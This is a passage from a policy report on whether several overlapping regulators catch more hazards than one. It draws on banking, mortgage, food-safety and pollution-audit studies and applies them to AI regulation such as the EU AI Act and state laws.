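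If two regulators must both agree before a product is blocked, a dangerous product is more likely to get through than if either could block it alone. A checker also does little good if it can neither stop a decision nor reach the person who can, as the Challenger launch illustrates. Landau and Chisholm report that during the Apollo programme a top-level unit outside the normal chain of command reviewed every critical decision, including launches. The shuttle programme cut many such safeguards to save money. On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, asked for a postponement because they were worried about the rubber seals. Their warning never reached the official who made the final decision.

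Delaying a beneficial technology can also lead to deaths. In *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies*, Heimann compared NASA with the FDA's handling of new AIDS drugs, where patients could die waiting for a slow approval.

Whether a second veto is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful dangerous products are. If 20 of every 1,000 AI products are dangerous, a second regulator with its own veto stops about three more of them and blocks about 88 more safe ones. The second veto is then worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous product does more than about 28 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon easily meets this test, but a program that sorts customer complaints probably doesn't.

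Where EU laws overlap, each authority can usually act on its own, which resembles the "either may block" rule. Under Anthropic's bill, by contrast, the government and a court would both have had to agree to block a model. If the court erred as often as the agency, 36% of dangerous models would get through, but there would be very few mistaken bans.

The two-of-three rule reduces both errors compared with a single regulator. *Design of Decision-Making Organizations* covers all the structures between the extremes and how to choose the most reliable one. Regulators seldom vote on a product, though. The nearest equivalent is perhaps the EDPB, whose members vote when national data protection authorities cannot agree on a case.

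### Capture and regulator-shopping

An industry captures an agency when the agency starts to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. Gersen notes that capturing several agencies costs an interest group more than capturing one. This protects the public only if either regulator can block a product on its own, because a company then has to win over both. If both must agree to block it, winning over one is enough. The protection also fails when both regulators answer to the same politicians, because a company can lobby the politicians who set their budgets.

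Overlapping regulators are more expensive to monitor as well as to influence. A large AI developer can afford lobbyists at five agencies, but a patients' group may struggle to follow one. Adding regulators could therefore weaken the public's influence more than the industry's.

Critics of divided authority also complain that companies shop for the mildest regulator. The usual example is American banking, where institutions could choose to be regulated only by the weakest supervisor. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, suggest that Congress might have done better to create more overlap, so that banks could not escape the other regulators. Suppose one regulator misses 20% of hazards and another misses 40%. If a company can choose between them, it can pick the second, and 40% of hazards will be missed. If both regulate the company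 and their misses are independent, only 8% will be.

Regulator shopping is an argument against letting companies choose who oversees them. AI law gives them several such choices, including which country's sandbox to enter and, under the Illinois audit law, which auditor to pay. Assigning each company a single regulator would remove the choice, but so would making every regulator's rules apply.

### Overlapping and underlapping jurisdiction

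Gersen classifies jurisdiction by whether an agency holds its authority alone or shares it, and by whether every part of the field falls under some agency's authority. Overlap occurs where two agencies have authority. Gersen uses "underlap" for areas where no agency has authority, which this report calls gaps.

Regulatory overlaps and gaps are connected because lawmakers cannot draw perfect boundaries. When it is unclear whether two agencies both have authority over something, it is often also unclear whether either does. Agencies sometimes deny that they have authority. The US Environmental Protection Agency argued before the Supreme Court that it could not regulate greenhouse gases, and the FDA maintained for many years that it had no authority over tobacco. An AI companion that gives users medical advice could go unregulated if a medical regulator called it entertainment and a consumer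 regulator called it medicine. Lawmakers who are unsure where such products belong have to risk having either two regulators or none, and for dangerous products having two is usually safer.

Gersen suggests that Congress could even leave the boundaries between agencies vague on purpose, so that agencies develop expertise to claim jurisdiction. The drawback is that agencies may race to be first and issue hasty rules. South Korean regulators' competing bills on online platforms and AI users show how that race might look.

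### Paperwork and scarce staff

Every additional regulator also takes time from the developer's safety staff. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues) linked redundant agencies to higher compliance costs for contractors on Chinese public projects. Such costs affect safety only if they cause the developer to miss more hazards.

Suppose the developer's own team misses 30% of hazards and one regulator misses 20% of those, so that 6% reach the public. Adding an equally good second regulator cuts this to 3.6% if the two succeed or fail together in half of cases and independently in the rest. The extra paperwork would cancel this gain if it raised the team's miss rate from 30% to 50%. That is hard to imagine at a company with hundreds of safety researchers, but it is possible at a start-up where the engineer who tests the product also fills in the forms.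 If the regulators rely on each other so much that the pair catches no more than one would alone, any time the team loses to paperwork makes the product less safe.

Regulators are short of staff too, as the data protection authorities' struggle with complaints showed. If qualified engineers are scarce, a second regulator may have to recruit them from the first.

Suppose 20 engineers in one agency miss 20% of hazards, and each additional engineer cuts the remaining misses by the same proportion. Ten engineers would then miss 45%. Two independent agencies of ten would together miss 20%, the same as the single agency. If half of their cases share a common cause, the two small agencies would miss 32%. A second AI regulator is therefore worth having if it brings in new people or different expertise, but probably not if it divides the same small pool of experts.

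Coordination can save staff time, and Freeman and Rossi argue that it can also preserve competition between agencies. How much independence the agencies lose depends on what they share. Two regulators that accept the same file from a developer lose little, since both would have read much the same documents anyway. But if one adopts the other's test results, the second check largely disappears. If the second regulator has few engineers, it would do better to run its own tests than to review a developer's report that the first has already reviewed.

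## What studies of regulatory overlap have found

Nobody knows what share of hazards a regulator misses, because most missed hazards stay hidden until they do harm. Researchers who study overlap have therefore measured things they can count, such as bank failures, loan defaults and company overheads. The best studies come from American finance, where state and federal regulators have worked side by side since 1863 and keep detailed records. Far fewer studies cover safety outside finance, and almost none cover AI.

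### Two examiners for one bank

Comparing banks under different regulators reveals little, because a bank chooses its regulator when it chooses a state or national charter, and a reckless bank may choose the milder one. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a 1994 law under which state and federal examiners take turns inspecting healthy state-chartered banks. The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Each round lasts 12 months, or 18 for smaller banks, and this schedule determines who inspects a bank, whatever its condition. Both sets of examiners apply the same rules and score the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble), so any steady difference in scores comes from the examiners.

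Federal bank examiners were much tougher than state examiners. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of the downgrades to a score of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so they undid some of the federal downgrades a year or so later. While a federal examiner was in charge, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less. Their lending grew at the same rate under both, so the tougher supervision did not visibly reduce credit to borrowers.

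The best evidence that the tougher examiners were right is what happened to the banks afterwards. A bank whose federal and state scores differed by one standard deviation more than usual was 40% more likely to end up on the regulators' list of problem banks. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove leniency caused the trouble, and that the ideal number of troubled banks is above zero because banks have to take some risks. In the 2014 journal version of *Inconsistent Regulators*, they wrote that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective, whereas the draft had stated this as fact.

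Local jobs seem to have been the main reason state examiners were milder. A rise of one standard deviation in a state's unemployment widened the gap between state and federal scores by about half, so state examiners were most lenient when banks were under most strain. States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, stayed closer to the federal scores. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them, and the states whose examiners moved into finance most often were the tougher ones.

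When the rotation began, state banks went from having both examiners in every round to having one at a time, while the rules stayed the same. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar national banks, whose supervision did not change, for two years before and after. The state banks' overheads fell, as the reform intended, but their scores also improved, they reported fewer bad loans, and they held slightly less capital. The better scores probably reflect weaker supervision rather than healthier banks, because scores in the rest of the data also improve whenever the federal examiner is away.

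State regulators disliked these conclusions. Their professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers a letter commenting on an early draft, and critics told American Banker (*Are State Regulators Too Lax?*) that they objected to the choice of researchers. Two of the four then worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the regulators that the paper reflected well on. That is a fair reason to read the paper carefully, but a fixed schedule determined which examiner saw which bank, so the researchers had little room to pick flattering comparisons. A more serious limit is that the rotation includes only banks with a score of 1 or 2 and excludes the largest banks.

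The clearest case involving a large bank is Washington Mutual, a $300 billion savings bank that failed in September 2008. A congressional investigation blamed much of the failure on delay while its two regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC, disagreed over how to treat it.

### When federal rules displaced state lending laws

In February 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, exempted them from most state laws on mortgage lending. Many states had restricted predatory loans, for example by limiting penalties for early repayment, and federal law was much looser. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey the state laws, so researchers could compare them with the newly exempt national banks in the same states.

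Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, followed about 1.1 million subprime and similar loans that lenders had resold to investors. They counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. Their calculation for fixed-rate refinancing loans runs as follows:

1. Before the exemption, national banks' loans in states with strong laws had 35% lower odds of default than their loans in states without such laws, after allowing for the borrower's credit score, local house prices and so on.
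2. After the exemption the advantage shrank to 14%, which means that the relative odds rose by about 32%.
3. Some of that rise reflects a worsening market. For independent companies in the same states, whose rules had not changed, the relative odds rose by about a tenth.
4. Dividing one rise by the other leaves an increase of 20%, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the exemption.

About 12% of the fixed-rate refinancing loans defaulted, so a 20% increase in the odds means roughly two more defaults per hundred loans. These loans made up about one in six in the sample. For adjustable-rate refinancing, the effect was only about 1% in 2004 and zero in the next two years, and national banks' home-purchase loans performed no worse than the market's.

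Ding and colleagues call their results "compelling support" for letting states exceed a federal minimum, which is too strong because the effect shows up clearly in only one of four types of loan. That type is refinancing, where state laws were usually strictest and an exemption should therefore matter most. The sample also leaves out loans that had ended before December 2006, and the study could not measure what borrowers lost in fees without defaulting. According to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010), a programme for state attorneys general at Columbia Law School paid for the work. Attorneys general enforce the laws that the OCC had displaced, so the funder had an interest in the result.

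*Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) found that after the exemption, national banks were about 14% more likely than other lenders to include a penalty for early repayment, in a sample where about 30% of loans had one. The national banks' new borrowers had credit scores about 40 points lower. Lenders still under state law could not copy the penalties, so they competed with risky features that the state laws had not restricted, such as interest-only payments, but only in counties where national banks had a large share of the market. Their loans in those counties were also 3.5% more likely to default.

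The abstract of the published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), keeps the findings on repayment penalties and competitors but does not mention defaults. The evidence for the change in what lenders offered is therefore stronger than the evidence for the damage it did.

Defenders of the exemption have argued that most subprime loans came from lenders it did not cover. This is a good argument against blaming the whole mortgage crisis on preemption, but it is weaker if uncovered lenders were reacting to covered ones. Lenders could also change regulators. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched from state to national charters in 2004, and the exempt share of high-cost loans in states with strong laws rose from 16% in 2004 to 46% in 2007. Countrywide, a very large mortgage lender, left the OCC for the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, after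 the OCC began to scrutinize its property appraisals more closely.

The bank-examiner study found that federal regulators applied the same rules on banks' soundness more strictly than state regulators did. The mortgage studies instead examined which consumer protection rules applied at all, and found the federal rules looser. Neither level of government is reliably stricter, which is a reason to be wary of any general claim that state or federal regulators protect people better.

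### What overlap costs companies

Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, measured the costs of regulatory overlap for listed American companies in every industry. They used software to sort the contents of the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, and scored each topic by how widely its text was spread across agencies. The score is 1 minus the sum of the agencies' squared shares of the words. If one agency writes 75% of the words on a topic and another writes 25%, the score is 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625), or 0.375. Nuclear materials and aviation inspections have the lowest scores, at about that level. Freedom of information, which every agency has to deal with, scores about 0.95. Each company's score is the average of the topic scores, weighted by how much of its annual report deals with each topic.

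Companies with higher scores for regulatory overlap did slightly worse the following year. When the score rose by one standard deviation, overheads rose by 3.8% of a standard deviation, productivity fell by 3.2% and return on assets by almost 5%. These companies also had about six fewer competitors, a large difference given that the median company has 26. The study compared each company with itself in other years and with others in its industry, so the results don't simply reflect lower earnings in heavily regulated industries. They are still correlations, and the score is based on word counts, so it can be high when two agencies write at length about the same topic without duplicating any requirements.

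Kalmenovitz and colleagues also tried to separate duplication from inconsistency. They reasoned that requirements are unlikely to clash when agencies write a document together. Companies that dealt mainly with jointly written topics were harmed less, and the researchers concluded that inconsistency does more damage than duplication. But in the paper's 2022 version, the effect on overheads was only about a fifth smaller for these companies (0.432 rather than 0.545). This suggests that joint rules are worth having but are unlikely to remove most of the burden.

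The paper later appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025. According to its abstract, overlap also makes small companies more likely to leave an industry. In a summary from April 2026, Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that federal employees are more likely to be promoted when their agency expands into subjects outside its core expertise. Some overlap may therefore exist because it suits the agencies, not because Congress wanted a second check.

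Companies facing more agencies also spent less on lobbying, presumably because they could not tell whom to lobby. That fits the argument that several agencies are harder to capture than one. The study provides no other evidence on the benefits of overlap because it measured only effects on companies. If a second agency prevented a hundred deaths and cost a manufacturer 1% of its profits, only the lost profits would appear in the data.

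### Counting cyber reporting rules

Governments mostly review regulatory overlap by counting the overlapping rules. EEI (2025), the trade association of American electric companies, reports that in September 2023 a council led by the US Department of Homeland Security found 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents. The department made eight recommendations for streamlining the requirements and proposed three changes to the law.

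Three years on, the rules had not become fewer. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a July review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, identified 117 federal regulations on cybersecurity from 37 agencies. Eighty of them oblige companies to report something:

| What companies must report | Regulations | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | 48 | 27 |
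| Security plans or other technical information | 52 | 26 |
| Reviews, audits or assessments | 25 | 15 |

The department and the auditors searched in different ways, so the rise from 45 to 48 may not reflect a real increase. But a rule that Congress ordered in 2022 to collect reports from critical industries was still unfinished. Until its drafters agree on exemptions with other agencies, it will add a requirement without replacing any. The auditors judged that harmonisation had made limited progress.

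The incident-reporting regulations are described only as "potentially duplicative". Fifteen of them apply in the financial sector, for example, but some cover credit unions and others cover derivatives exchanges, and no single firm is subject to all of them. A count of rules gives an upper limit on overlap and doesn't measure how much work firms duplicate.

The evidence on the burden itself comes from industry. In September 2025 GAO convened a panel of seven representatives, each from a different sector, and some of them described redundant work. Several participants in GAO's panels also said that reporting to many agencies left them less time to respond to the incident. If so, overlap would be making people less safe, as the previous section described for small AI developers. Nobody has measured this effect, however, and some industry figures are doubtful. EEI told Congress that one electric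 company expected to file about 65,000 reports by 2033 under the proposed rule, while the government expected about 200,000 from all companies nationwide. One company is unlikely to account for a third of the total, so at least one of these estimates is probably badly wrong.

### Eggs and factory chimneys

Food safety is the standard American example of divided authority outside finance. Some 15 federal agencies apply at least 30 laws on it, and Congress's auditors have listed it as a high-risk programme since 2007. In 2010 producers recalled about half a billion eggs after a salmonella outbreak that investigators traced to two businesses in Iowa. Department of Agriculture staff who graded eggs for size and quality at one of them had noted dirty conditions but had not told the FDA. The FDA was responsible for the safety of the eggs and had never inspected the business.

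Two agencies therefore had a reason to be interested in the same eggs, and one of them had staff on site. Their presence did not help because nobody was responsible for passing on what they saw. A single food agency might have done better, but so might a duty to report. The AI Act creates a duty of this kind by requiring market surveillance authorities to share documents with equality bodies.

Studies showing that a second check prevented accidents are hard to find, partly because accidents are rare and regulators seldom add checks at random. The closest is a pollution experiment that the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions, which gave the auditors a reason to report favorable results. Many reported factories that exceeded the limit as just within it. For two years,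 the researchers tried a different system in about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the second measurement did alone. But it is evidence that checking auditors' work can reduce harm. The original system closely resembles the audits that Illinois now requires of AI developers, who choose and pay their own auditors.

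### What anyone has measured about AI

Nearly all figures on the cost of AI compliance are forecasts, and most come from organisations with a stake in them, including DIGITALEUROPE's estimate of almost €600,000 for a small company and Etemad's estimate for Canadian assessments. A 2021 study led by CEPS estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. The European Commission, which was about to propose the AI Act, paid for the study. Hacker, Kilian and Costas recorded complaints about overlap in their interviews but did not estimate the costs.

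The two European estimates are closer than they look, since the lower one covers only part of the AI Act and assumes a company that has no quality management system yet. Neither measures the cost of overlap. The maker of the X-ray software already runs a quality management system under medical device law, so its cost of overlap is the cost of whatever it must add or document a second time. A start-up selling hiring software may have to build everything from scratch, but it would face most of that cost even if the AI Act were the only law in force. Estimating the cost of overlap would require comparing similar companies under one law and under two, and no published study appears to have done this for AI.

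There is even less evidence about effects on safety. The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027, so they can have had little effect yet except through companies' preparation. California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026, and the companies have published the plans it requires. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety plans voluntarily in 2023, so a plan in 2026 is weak evidence that the law produced it. A published plan is also weak evidence of what a company does, as xAI's cursory one suggests. A useful study would have to examine behaviour, such as whether developers test for more hazards, delay more releases or report incidents they would once have kept quiet.

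### How far the older evidence reaches

The bank-examiner study probably applies best to the EU, where 27 member states will apply the same AI Act. A national authority may well go easier on a large local employer in a recession, as state examiners did, and an authority with few trained engineers may miss problems that a better-funded one would catch. The gap between authorities could be wider than in banking, and would be harder to see, because bank examiners had decades of practice with a common scoring system and AI regulators have no such system.

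When bank regulators began taking turns examining banks, the check they dropped was often the stricter one. This is the best available warning about letting regulators rely on each other's checks. Two authorities that examine an AI system in alternate years, or accept each other's tests, save money at once, but they lose protection if the check they drop is the stricter one. Frequent changes are also a bigger difficulty in AI than in banking, because a developer may replace a model several times between yearly examinations.

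The mortgage studies cover a particular kind of preemption, in which weak federal rules replaced strict state ones. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have been similar. The FRONTIER Act would replace the state duties it removes with federal ones, so the mortgage evidence counts against it only to the extent that the federal duties turn out weaker or the agency doesn't enforce them. The reaction of competitors may be the more general lesson. The few frontier developers watch each other far more closely than lenders in a county do, so if one gains permission to skip a safeguard, the others will feel pressure to cut corners wherever their own rules allow.

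Overriding a state's rule on AI training could also do wider damage than overriding its mortgage law. Lenders could write different contracts for North Carolina and Ohio, so each state's mortgage law mainly protected its own borrowers. Developers seldom train separate models for separate states, so overriding one state's training rule would remove its protection everywhere and leave researchers with no unaffected states for comparison.

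The cost study is the hardest to apply to AI because it covers only publicly traded companies and federal agencies, whereas many AI start-ups are private and most of their complaints concern states or foreign countries. The average effects it found are small, but its finding on small companies suggests that overlap would affect start-ups more than the average company.

Differences in how the EU applies its AI rules may happen to produce better evidence on regulatory overlap in AI. Makers of hiring software must meet the high-risk requirements eight months before makers of AI medical devices, and machinery will get its AI rules by a different legal route from lifts or toys. Researchers could compare these groups much as they compared national banks with independent mortgage companies. They would need records from before December 2027, so somebody has to start collecting them now.
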